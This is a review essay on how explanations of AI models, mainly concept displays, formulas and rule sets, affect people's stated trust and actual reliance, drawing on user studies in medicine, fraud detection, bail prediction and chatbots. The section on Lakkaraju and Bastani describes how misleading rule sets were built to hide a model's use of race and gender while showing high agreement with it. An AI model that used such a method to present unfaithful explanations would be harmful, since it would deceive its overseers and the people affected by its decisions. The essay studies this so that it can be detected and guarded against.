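People may trust an answer more when they see a sensible set of concepts or steps with it, even if the model did not use them to reach the answer. Testing this requires a measure of trust. Most studies of explanations ask participants to rate their trust in a model, and count a higher rating as a success. Miller (2022) objects to this practice in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* because a rating measures stated trust but not reliance, and does not show whether the model deserves that trust. If a model is worse than its users think, a good explanation should lower their trust.

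### Stated trust and reliance

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives a diagnosis along with the established signs of melanoma it detected in the picture. Dermatologists reported more confidence in their diagnoses and more trust in this system than in ordinary AI support. According to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, 116 clinicians took part. This is good evidence that concept-like explanations raise stated trust, but a rating of the whole system cannot show whether dermatologists became more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

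In a later study from the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism, that the earlier findings rested mainly on self-reports, which people may adjust to what they think researchers expect. They had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 pictures each, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then with its explanations too. Average accuracy on melanomas and harmless moles rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. However, the dermatologists always saw the explanations after they had already diagnosed the same pictures once, so part of the small gain may come from a second look.

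According to Miller, a proper test of trust must give participants a task with measurable results and something to lose, such as a cash bonus, and leave them free to use the model or not. The researchers must also vary how good the model is, for example by adding random errors to one of two copies. After using both copies for a while, participants choose which one will handle the next task, without seeing its answer. A helpful explanation should make them choose the better copy more often.

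Hiding the answer matters because agreement is ambiguous. A doctor who says "melanoma" after the model does may be following it, or may have reached the same diagnosis alone. Another way round this is to ask for an estimate before and after the advice and calculate the weight of advice:

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone values a flat at $1.0 million, sees the model's estimate of $1.4 million, and settles on $1.1 million. The weight is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, because the person moved a quarter of the way to the model's estimate. A weight of 1 means the person adopted the model's estimate.

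Miller would keep the ratings as well, because people may refuse to use a system that they say they distrust.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Two groups have tested how people use concept bottleneck models when making their own decisions. The first was Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the model's diagnosis and its scores for 22 clinical concepts, and could move a slider for each concept to see whether the diagnosis would change. The model was right about seven of the ten photographs.

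Seven clinicians used the sliders, in 32 of the 120 cases. In the other 88 cases, the clinician's diagnosis matched the model's 82 per cent of the time. In the 32 cases with interventions, it matched the model's original diagnosis 66 per cent of the time. Furby and colleagues compare these figures with the model's accuracy of 70 per cent. They conclude that clinicians over-trusted the model when they did not intervene, and that intervening helped them trust it to the right degree.

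This conclusion is too strong, because agreeing with a model as often as it is right does not make someone's trust appropriate. A perfect clinician would agree with this model on the seven photographs it got right. A clinician who accepted all three of its mistakes and rejected three of its correct diagnoses would also agree with it seven times out of ten, but would be right only four times.

The clinicians also chose when to intervene. They may have used the sliders because the diagnosis already looked wrong, in which case low agreement led to the interventions rather than resulting from them. The 70 per cent figure covers all ten photographs, and the model may have done worse on the cases that prompted interventions. The sample was very small, and two clinicians made nearly 60 of the 93 slider changes. Clinicians who intervened were right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per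 cent for those who never did. No one diagnosed the photographs without the model, so the study cannot show whether the model helped.

The clinicians' corrections mostly made the concepts more accurate, but they didn't make the model's diagnoses more accurate. Furby and colleagues think the model used the concepts differently than the clinicians did. Leakage could have the same effect, as in the biopsy example.

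In the second part of the study, 104 lay participants played one game of blackjack alone and 14 with advice. Half were advised by a model that chose the best move in 98.9 per cent of test hands, and the rest by one that did so in 81.3 per cent. Some saw only the recommended move, while others also saw concepts such as the total of their cards. Seeing the concepts raised participants' agreement with the accurate model from 80 to 85 per cent, and with the weaker one from 70 to 74 per cent. It also raised the share of correct moves from 84.6 to 91.0 per cent with the accurate model, and from 78.1 to 81.4 per cent with the weaker one. Both effects were only just statistically significant, with 13 people in each group.

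Players who could adjust the sliders did so on about 60 moves. They agreed with the model's first recommendation on 77 per cent of these and with its final one on 83 per cent, but they did not play significantly better than other players. Furby and colleagues warn that interventions can lead to over-trust. But a player can also raise agreement by adjusting the sliders until the model recommends the move the player already wanted. And the model was right 99 per cent of the time, so people who agreed with it 80 per cent of the time were relying on it too little.

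### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, by Bogani, Debole and colleagues, is a much larger test, with 705 participants across two studies after exclusions. In one study, people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they decided whether a bird was a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about exactly eight. The five most accurate people in each group received a £5 bonus, so following bad advice could cost participants the bonus. They never learned whether their answers were correct.

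Participants worked under one of four conditions. The first group had no help, and the second saw only the model's answer (the label). The third also saw six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails or "striped chest" for birds, each in a box that was blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't. The fourth could also click a box to change it and see whether the answer changed. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

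| Help | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and concepts people could change | 83 | 83 |

Concepts added little to overall accuracy. With emails, all three kinds of help were better than none, and they did not differ significantly from each other. With birds, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better than people with the label alone.

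The emails that the model got wrong are a more direct test of over-reliance. People who saw only the model's label classified 55 per cent of these correctly and repeated the model's error on the other 45 per cent. People who also saw fixed concepts classified 68 per cent correctly. When the model was right, the two groups did about equally well, so the concepts didn't just make people more suspicious of all the model's labels. These results are the opposite of what the DisARM paper's warning would suggest.

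The difference was barely significant, though, and each person saw only two such emails. It did not recur in the bird study. Even in the email study, people with fixed concepts did about as well on the model's mistakes as people with no help. Possibly a bare label misleads some people who would otherwise have judged correctly, and the concepts bring their attention back to the email.

### Correcting the concepts

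When people could change the concepts, they were more likely to change those the model had got wrong than those it had got right. In the email study, they changed 22 per cent of the wrong concepts and 9 per cent of the correct ones. With birds, the figures were 33 and 5 per cent. But they left most errors uncorrected, and more than a third of the people who could click on the boxes never did.

Corrections were associated with better decisions only in the bird study, where people were right 88 per cent of the time when they changed something and 79 per cent of the time when they didn't. Excluding people who never clicked raised the interactive group's accuracy to 86 per cent, significantly above the label-only group. But more attentive people may be both more likely to click and more accurate. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding the same kind of people from the email study produced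 no comparable improvement. This is some evidence against the objection, but extra effort may help more with unfamiliar birds than with emails.

Bogani and colleagues think the concepts helped more with birds because the bird concepts were easier to judge. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed 90 per cent of the time for birds but only 74 per cent for emails. Another possible reason is that correcting concepts could fix the bird model's errors but could do little on average for the email model. The bird model was 81.4 per cent accurate using its own concepts, and would have identified all 59 test birds correctly with the true value of every concept. With true concepts, the email model's accuracy would have risen only from 92.3 to 93 per cent.

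### Lower trust after seeing the concepts

Participants rated eight statements about their trust in the model. The overall score did not differ significantly in either study between people who saw only the label and people who saw concepts. The only difference was that people who had changed at least one concept agreed less than label-only users that the system could outperform a novice. On a seven-point scale, their median rating was 3.5 for emails and 4 for birds, compared with 4 and 5 among label-only users.

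Concept mistakes may also have made people reject good advice. In an exploratory analysis of birds that the model had identified correctly, people who could not change the concepts were less likely to accept the answer when more of the concepts were wrong. Each wrong concept multiplied the odds of acceptance by 0.72. If 90 per cent of people accept a correct answer when all the concepts are right, about 87 per cent would accept it when one is wrong. The decline was not significant by itself, but it differed significantly from the pattern among people who could change the concepts, who showed no such decline. No bird had more than two wrong concepts, so the study did not test the effect of more errors.

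A user can reasonably reject a correct answer because of a wrong concept. If the model labels a plain chest as striped, the user has reason to doubt the rest of its output. But under-reliance can also do harm, and a readable display may cause it by exposing mistakes that don't affect the answer.

Some of the mistakes that people saw may have come from the concepts' new names rather than from the model. The researchers renamed several concepts to make them easier to understand. They had trained one bird concept on the label "brown crown", for instance, but told participants it meant "crested head", with a crest defined as a tuft of feathers. A detector for brown crowns would often be wrong about whether a bird has a tuft.

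The boxes also hid how strongly the model had detected each concept, because they were either blue or grey while the model calculated its answer from graded scores between −1 and 1. Participants read in the instructions that the same detected concepts could lead to different answers, because the strength of each detection mattered. Clicking on a grey box with a score of −0.5 changed the score to 1, the strongest possible "yes", so users could see the effect of certainty about a concept but not the effect of a slightly higher score. Bogani and colleagues chose this display because partial degrees of a striped chest might confuse people. They criticise Furby and colleagues for using continuous sliders for yes-or-no concepts. Neither group compared the two displays, so these studies provide no evidence that on/off concepts produce more trust than graded ones.

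These results don't support the simple claim that readable concepts make people over-trust a model, at least when nobody has designed the explanation to mislead.

### A transparent model that hid its mistakes

The best evidence for the opposite concern comes from a simpler kind of model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 people estimate the prices of flats in New York with the help of a formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each flat, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms, so there were no latent variables to interpret. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its result. The researchers chose flats for which the two-fact and eight-fact formulas gave the same rounded price, so on almost every flat, any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

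People who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's price. But on ordinary flats, they didn't follow the model more closely than people who saw only the result of the eight-input version. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices. People in every group would have done better on ordinary flats by adopting the model's price than by adjusting it.

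The model's formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. To test whether people would notice the problem, the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula, including the bathroom figure that caused the error, corrected this price less than people who could not.

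In the third experiment, people priced all the flats themselves before they learned about the model, and this time seeing the formula made no difference to how far they corrected the unusual prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula normally gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. Estimating the prices first would have led people to look at the flat itself.

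They tested this idea in a fourth experiment by showing some people a red warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula corrected the model less than people who didn't, as before, but with it there was no significant difference. This fits the information overload explanation but doesn't prove it. The warning told people exactly what to look for, so it would probably have helped regardless of why they had missed the unusual combination.

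### Feedback about outcomes

People's reliance on a model may depend more on seeing how well it performs than on seeing how it works. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, tested both with 1,511 people, who predicted whether couples at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. Participants gave a probability for each couple, then saw an AI prediction and could revise their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the model's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Separately, some learned after each prediction whether the couple had wanted a second date.

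The charts had no robust effect on the weight people gave to the AI's advice and no detectable effect on accuracy. Learning the outcomes raised the average weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in each of two experiments, but it improved accuracy only slightly in the first experiment and not significantly in the second.

This seems to be because feedback made people's reactions more extreme. Suppose someone starts at 40 per cent and the AI predicts 60. Moving to 70 gives a weight of 1.5, which overshoots the advice, while moving to 30 gives a weight of −0.5, which contradicts it. With feedback, the share of predictions that overshot rose from 8.5 to 21.3 per cent, and the share that contradicted the advice from 3.2 to 6.6 per cent. People were especially likely to go against the AI's advice after following it and finding that their first guess had been better.

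The higher average is therefore a doubtful measure of trust, since people who go well beyond the advice raise it without really following the advice. The form of the feedback may have encouraged them, because a couple either wants a second date or doesn't, and a sensible prediction of 70 per cent can look too timid when the answer is yes.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that people can build justified trust in a model by observing how it behaves, without understanding its workings. For instance, heart patients gradually come to rely on a new pacemaker by checking their pulse. Shen concludes that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. The results from Ahn and colleagues partly support this, because outcomes changed behaviour more reliably than explanations did. They also show that people can draw the wrong conclusion from ten outcomes given one at a time. A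 pacemaker patient can check the same pulse many times, but a few couples provide very little evidence about a model that is right 79 per cent of the time.

### Why the results differ

The main difference may be where the mistake was. In the bird study, the model's errors came from misread concepts, and a user could find them by comparing six boxes with a photograph. In the housing study, every fact about the flat was correct, but the formula combined them badly. To notice this, people had to stop reading the formula and ask whether a one-bedroom flat would have three bathrooms. A concept display should therefore help most when the model has misread a concept and the user can check it, and much less when the model combines correct concepts badly.

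If its name is accurate, a named concept is easier to check than a heatmap, which shows only which part of the image influenced the model. Chanda and colleagues describe this problem with heatmaps in dermatology. If a heatmap highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist who finds a sign of melanoma there will assume that the model used it, although the model may have used a ruler or a pen mark in the same area.

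The difficulty of the task, or at least how difficult people think it is, probably matters too. Without help, people did about equally well with emails and birds, but across all conditions they chose the highest confidence rating for 25 per cent of their answers about emails and 12 per cent of those about birds. Bogani and colleagues suggest that people who already feel sure have little reason to consult the concepts. Furby and colleagues similarly suspect that their clinicians treated the model as a second opinion, while lay players followed it when they were unsure. Over-reliance would then be most likely among users who cannot easily judge the concepts themselves. The email and bird tasks also differed in how objective the concepts were, so we can't tell from the two studies how much difficulty contributed.

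How much people have to read is another likely factor. Six boxes are well within the number of concepts that people say they are willing to read. In the housing study, the people who saw the eight-input formula had the most information, and in the first two experiments they were the worst at predicting the model's price and estimating the real one. Showing fewer details, or showing them only on request, might therefore prevent some of the harm. But many people will not ask for them, just as many participants never touched the boxes or sliders.

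It is still unclear whether active use improves decisions or whether careful people are just more active. Researchers could test this by requiring a random half of participants to mark each concept as right or wrong before answering. They could then compare how often each half follows the model when it is wrong and rejects it when it is right.

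## Experiments on how presentation changes trust

People in the housing study saw the formula that really set the price. A designer could have shown them a different formula that gave almost the same prices, and they could not have told the difference. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how this kind of substitution affects trust by keeping the same model and changing only its description. The share of people willing to use the model ranged from about one in ten to almost nine in ten, depending on the description.

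### Rules that left out race and gender

The model predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The data covered about 32,000 defendants in American state courts, with 37 facts about each. Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of these facts such a model should and shouldn't use. All of them rejected race and gender. They most wanted it to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted. It predicted 83 per cent of new cases correctly.

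This model was itself a set of if-then rules, so people could read it directly. Forty-one of the students saw either the real rules or one of three substitutes, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
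| Substitute A | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Substitute B | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Substitute C | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten people per group, one or two students could account for the difference between 70 and 88 per cent. The difference between the groups that saw race and gender and the groups that didn't is far too large to explain that way. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender. The instructions had warned them that the rules showed correlations, not causes, and each student saw the agreement figure.

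This is probably the experiment closest to the warning in the DisARM paper, because a partial view produced trust that the full view would have destroyed. But the students did not decide any cases and had nothing at stake, so the experiment measured stated trust rather than reliance. Lakkaraju and Bastani also set out to mislead, so their result shows that a readable description can mislead, but not how often ordinary descriptions do.

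### Why high agreement is not enough

To build the substitutes, a program first lists combinations of conditions that are common in the data, such as "aged 50 or over and has children". It then searches for a simple set of rules, built from them, that usually gives the same answer as the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani changed this search by deleting every condition that mentioned race or gender and adding a reward for each desired fact that appeared somewhere in the rules. The program uses only the model's outputs, so it works on any model.

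Their proof that even perfect agreement can mislead uses two facts, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. Users want the model to use x₁ and would object if it used x₂. The model answers yes when x₂ ≥ 0, but the explanation says it answers yes when x₁ ≥ 0. The explanation therefore matches the model's answer in every case while citing a fact the model never uses. Changing x₂ alone would expose this, since it could change the model's answer but not the answer the explanation predicts. Checking agreement on ordinary cases can't expose it, because x₁ and x₂ never differ there.

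Real facts are rarely identical, but several together can often stand in for a prohibited one, as a postcode can for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani give a limit for this situation. Call a model or explanation acceptable if it uses the desired facts and not the prohibited ones. Suppose that

- the best explanation of any kind disagrees with the model on a share L of cases,
- the best acceptable model disagrees with the original on a share r, and
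- insisting on an acceptable explanation of that second model adds a share a.

The acceptable explanation then disagrees with the original model on at most a fraction L + 2r + a of cases. The term r appears twice because the argument swaps the original model for the acceptable one and then back again. If each quantity is 1 per cent, the limit is 4 per cent, and the explanation will look accurate.

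Agreement is also an average, so it doesn't show which defendants the substitute and the model disagreed on. At 98.2 per cent agreement, substitute C gave a different answer from the model for roughly 140 of the about 8,000 defendants in the test data. If most of them belonged to one small group, the rules would describe the model badly for that group despite the high overall agreement.

Checking concepts against the input helped people in the bird study, but it does not help with substitute C. The display contains no errors about the defendant, so even a careful user who checked every condition against the defendant's file would find no mistake.

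### Explanations without content

Some explanations don't describe the model at all. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019), 30 people planned meals with a mock-up of a diet app. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, for example that the app uses age, weight and height to work out calorie needs. The other ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

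Afterwards, two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Eight of the ten people with empty explanations felt they had understood how the app processed the data, but only six with real explanations did.

The explanations may also have affected what people chose. Participants were planning for a mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody chose it in the group without explanations, but four people did in each of the other groups. However, the "empty" text promised the best result for following the recommendation, and the people who chose salad said they wanted the best result. They may have acted on that promise rather than on the appearance of a reason. The groups were also so small that Eiband and colleagues describe the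 results without running statistical tests.

Later work has not clearly confirmed the effect. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used a program to teach chess tactics to about a hundred people. When someone made a wrong move, the program recommended the right one. One group also read an empty explanation ("This move is the most advantageous") and another a useful one ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). The groups with and without explanations were about equally satisfied. People who read useful explanations didn't rate them as having more explanatory power than the empty ones, but they did better on later puzzles without help, averaging 0.129 against 0.102 on a measure that rewards speed and few mistakes. However, the researchers discarded 44 per cent of the test attempts as incomplete or careless.

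Unfaithful explanations can even reduce reliance on an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's advice when it came with a plausible but unfaithful explanation than when it came with none.

Stated trust and reliance can also move in opposite directions. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) had people label 15 tweets as offensive or not, then label them again while seeing a classifier's labels. Some people saw faithful highlights, which marked the four words that most influenced the classifier, some saw highlights on four random words, and some saw none. With a classifier that was 97 per cent accurate, stated trust was 3.0 without highlights and 2.7 with either kind. But people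 with faithful highlights switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one in 36 per cent of possible cases, compared with 17 per cent for random highlights and 6 per cent for none.

These percentages are imprecise because each group had roughly 30 people and the classifier was so accurate that each person had only about one chance to make that mistake. With a classifier that was 76 per cent accurate, the three figures were 12, 13 and 11 per cent. Faithful highlights may therefore encourage over-reliance mainly when people have seen the classifier make almost no other mistakes.

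### Choices in displaying discrete variables

Anyone who displays discrete variables has to decide what to call them, which examples to show, whether to include probabilities, which variables to leave out, and whether users can change them. Researchers have tested some of these decisions much more than others.

After training, a code is a number, and people may give it a name that implies too much. If a code responds to hospital corridors and the designer calls it "hospital", users will expect it to respond to an operating theatre too. In the bird study, the researchers themselves renamed a detector for brown crowns "crested head". *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) provides indirect evidence that such names could affect trust. People who saw explanations that made little sense to humans underestimated an image classifier's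 accuracy, whatever accuracy they had observed. A sensible name might make people overestimate the classifier's accuracy, but that is a guess. No experiment seems to have tested this directly by showing people the same variable under an accurate name and a flattering one.

The usual way to illustrate a variable is to show the inputs that activate it most, which hides its weaker and often messier uses. The feature that activates strongly on Python documentation and weakly on unrelated text would look like a clean detector of documentation. People find features easier to interpret from the strongest examples, but no one has tested whether those examples also make them trust the model more. Researchers could find out by showing half the users the strongest examples and the other half random examples of the variable being on.

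An on/off box doesn't show how sure the model is, so users can't tell which entries most need checking. The closest evidence comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Some participants saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and others also saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. Showing the confidence made no significant difference to any measure. However, it applied to the whole suggestion, and a probability beside one doubtful concept might be more useful because it would show users which concept to check.

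Among presentation choices, leaving variables out has the best evidence of changing trust, because Lakkaraju and Bastani tested it with race and gender. The students in their study seem to have concluded that a model didn't use race if its rules didn't mention it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) found that people more generally tend to infer things that explanations don't contain, and to be overconfident about those inferences. This tendency was stronger when the explanations were easy to understand.

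Controls could mislead people into feeling that they have tested the model when they have tested only the part they can see. If information also leaks through a concept's score or passes through a side channel, switching the concept off doesn't show what the model would do without it. No study seems to have compared controls that affect the model's output with controls that hardly affect it.

In the bail study, controls had the opposite effect. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other students an interactive tool for exploring the model. The students could ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of the six trusted the model. The sample was very small, and the tool worked because it let the students ask about race. A tool limited to the facts in substitute C would probably have reassured them.

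### The Neural Transparency study

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 ordinary users to write instructions for an emotional support chatbot and then talk to it for ten minutes. Before the conversation, 42 of them saw a circular chart, computed from the language model's internal state, that predicted how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy, humor, toxicity and sycophancy. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

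To find a direction for each trait, the researchers had the model answer questions under opposite instructions, for example to be warm or to be detached. They averaged its internal states for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a vector b. If a is the internal state at the end of a user's instructions, the trait's score is

s = (a · b) / |b|,

which measures how far a lies in the direction of b. They then rescaled the scores so that users could compare traits. The scores are continuous, so the study concerns displays of internal variables in general and not discreteness.

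After the conversation, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others (p = 0.042). They were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They revised their instructions about as often as the other group, and their final chatbots had similar trait scores. They still rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7.

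Karny and colleagues interpret this favourably. They suggest that transparency may have made people more comfortable or less uncertain, and that the chart didn't change behaviour because the task was easy and the session short. People did seem to need help, since their predictions differed systematically from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. They expected their chatbots to be more honest and less sycophantic than the scores indicated. The chart gave one participant a useful warning. This person had asked for honesty, saw from the chart that the model was giving it little weight, and then received false information from the chatbot.

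A less favourable reading is that an attractive display raised trust without giving people any better reason for it. Both groups ended up with much the same chatbots, so better chatbots can't explain the extra trust. If the chart had helped people judge when to trust a chatbot, trust should have risen where the chatbot scored well and fallen where it scored badly. Karny and colleagues don't report that comparison.

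The chart also showed users the same kind of wedge for every trait, which made its predictions look equally reliable when they weren't. To check the scores, the researchers generated instructions that asked for each trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only 34 per cent for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. This check compared the scores with the requested levels, not with how a chatbot then behaved in conversation.

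The chart may have had no effect on trust. The group that saw it had given slightly higher trust ratings beforehand, and the increase from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups. Trust after the conversation was the only significant result among seven such comparisons. If the seven were independent and the chart had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be 30 per cent. They overlap, so the true chance is probably lower, but the study needs repeating before anyone relies heavily on it.

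### Reasons to doubt the answer

Telling people why the model might be wrong can reduce over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants answered alone before seeing the AI's answer and confidence, then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower.

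The remedy was a counter-explanation, a short text giving one or two reasons why the AI's answer could be wrong. Showing it only when people's trust was above 8 reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10 to 23 per cent and raised accuracy by 8 to 20 per cent. Showing it every time helped less, and when the AI was overconfident, people did worse at moments of high trust than they did with no counter-explanation. A ten-second pause before the final decision, used only at moments of high trust, also reduced over-reliance.

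The approach also worked with a real language model. When trust was high, over-reliance fell from 56.4 to 42.4 per cent. When trust was low and people instead saw an argument for the model's answer, they rejected 44.4 per cent of correct answers, down from 65.1 per cent.

These comparisons cover only the moments when trust was high or low, and the counter-explanations may have affected who reached those moments, so the groups may not be fully comparable. The method also depends on people reporting their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier answers, and none identified high or low trust well. A concept display could offer an equivalent to the counter-explanations by pointing out the concept that counts most strongly against the model's answer. This would need no new text, but it has not been tested.

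### Deciding before seeing the answer

Buçinca and colleagues instead tried to make people think for themselves. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements. In a quarter of cases it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so its advice was wrong. Some participants saw the advice at once. Others saw it only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

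| When the AI was wrong | Advice at once | Decide, wait or click | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Copied the AI's whole wrong answer | 30% | 26% | – |

The delays reduced over-reliance in picking the ingredient, but the small difference for the whole answer was not significant. They also did not improve performance across all the meals, with right and wrong advice taken together. The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly from each other, so these results give no particular reason to make people decide before seeing the advice. Even with delays, people did much worse on the meals with wrong advice than people without any AI.

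People could have noticed the AI's mistake, because the missing ingredient was on the plate but not on the list. In the email and bird studies, people saw a grey box for each concept that the model had not detected. In this study they saw only what the AI had found, and a missing entry is probably easier to overlook than a labelled grey box. If so, a concept display should also show the variables that are off, though this makes the display longer.

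Delays can also make a product less pleasant to use. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions* (2026) notes that the measures that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones people find frustrating or cumbersome. A designer who wants people to keep using a product has a reason to leave these measures out.

### Sources and contradictions

Language models usually give reasons with their answers, and these reasons can persuade people whether or not the answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

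| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of the results for right and wrong answers. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, but adding an explanation undid most of that reduction. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong unaided.

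Sources can help people check an answer only if they open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. The sources also worked unusually well in this experiment because the links were real and relevant. Some participants said that links alone made an answer more credible, which would be harmful if the links were irrelevant or invented.

People agreed with 69.7 per cent of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3 per cent of those whose explanations were consistent. One contradictory answer stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three explanations had contradictions, and they arose by chance, so those three questions may have been easier to get right. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions for users. Software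 could similarly flag impossible combinations in a concept display, such as an animal with both fur and feathers, but it would miss mistakes that are consistent.

### Stating how much the display explains

The bail study shows that telling people how partial their view of a model is does not always solve the "partial view" problem raised in the DisARM paper. The students who saw substitute C also saw that it agreed with the model 98.2 per cent of the time. This figure was correct, but it measured how often two sets of rules gave the same answer, and the students cared about whether the model used race.

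Havasi and colleagues proposed a completeness score, which measures the share of the available information that the named concepts supply. It has a similar weakness. If a prohibited fact always matches a named concept, the score will be a perfect 1 even for a model that uses only the prohibited fact. A figure from an intervention would be more relevant, such as "changing only the defendant's race changes the prediction in 12 of 100 cases". Lakkaraju and Bastani also suggest causal explanations as a remedy, but they did not test whether people would understand such a statement or act on it.

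Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, would rather have experts check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes than add explanations afterwards to build trust. Their argument does not cover models designed to be interpretable, such as concept bottleneck models. Checking outcomes would avoid many of the problems with misleading displays and expose a model that is often wrong. But the bail model was right about 83 per cent of the time, and its overall accuracy would not have revealed that it used race.
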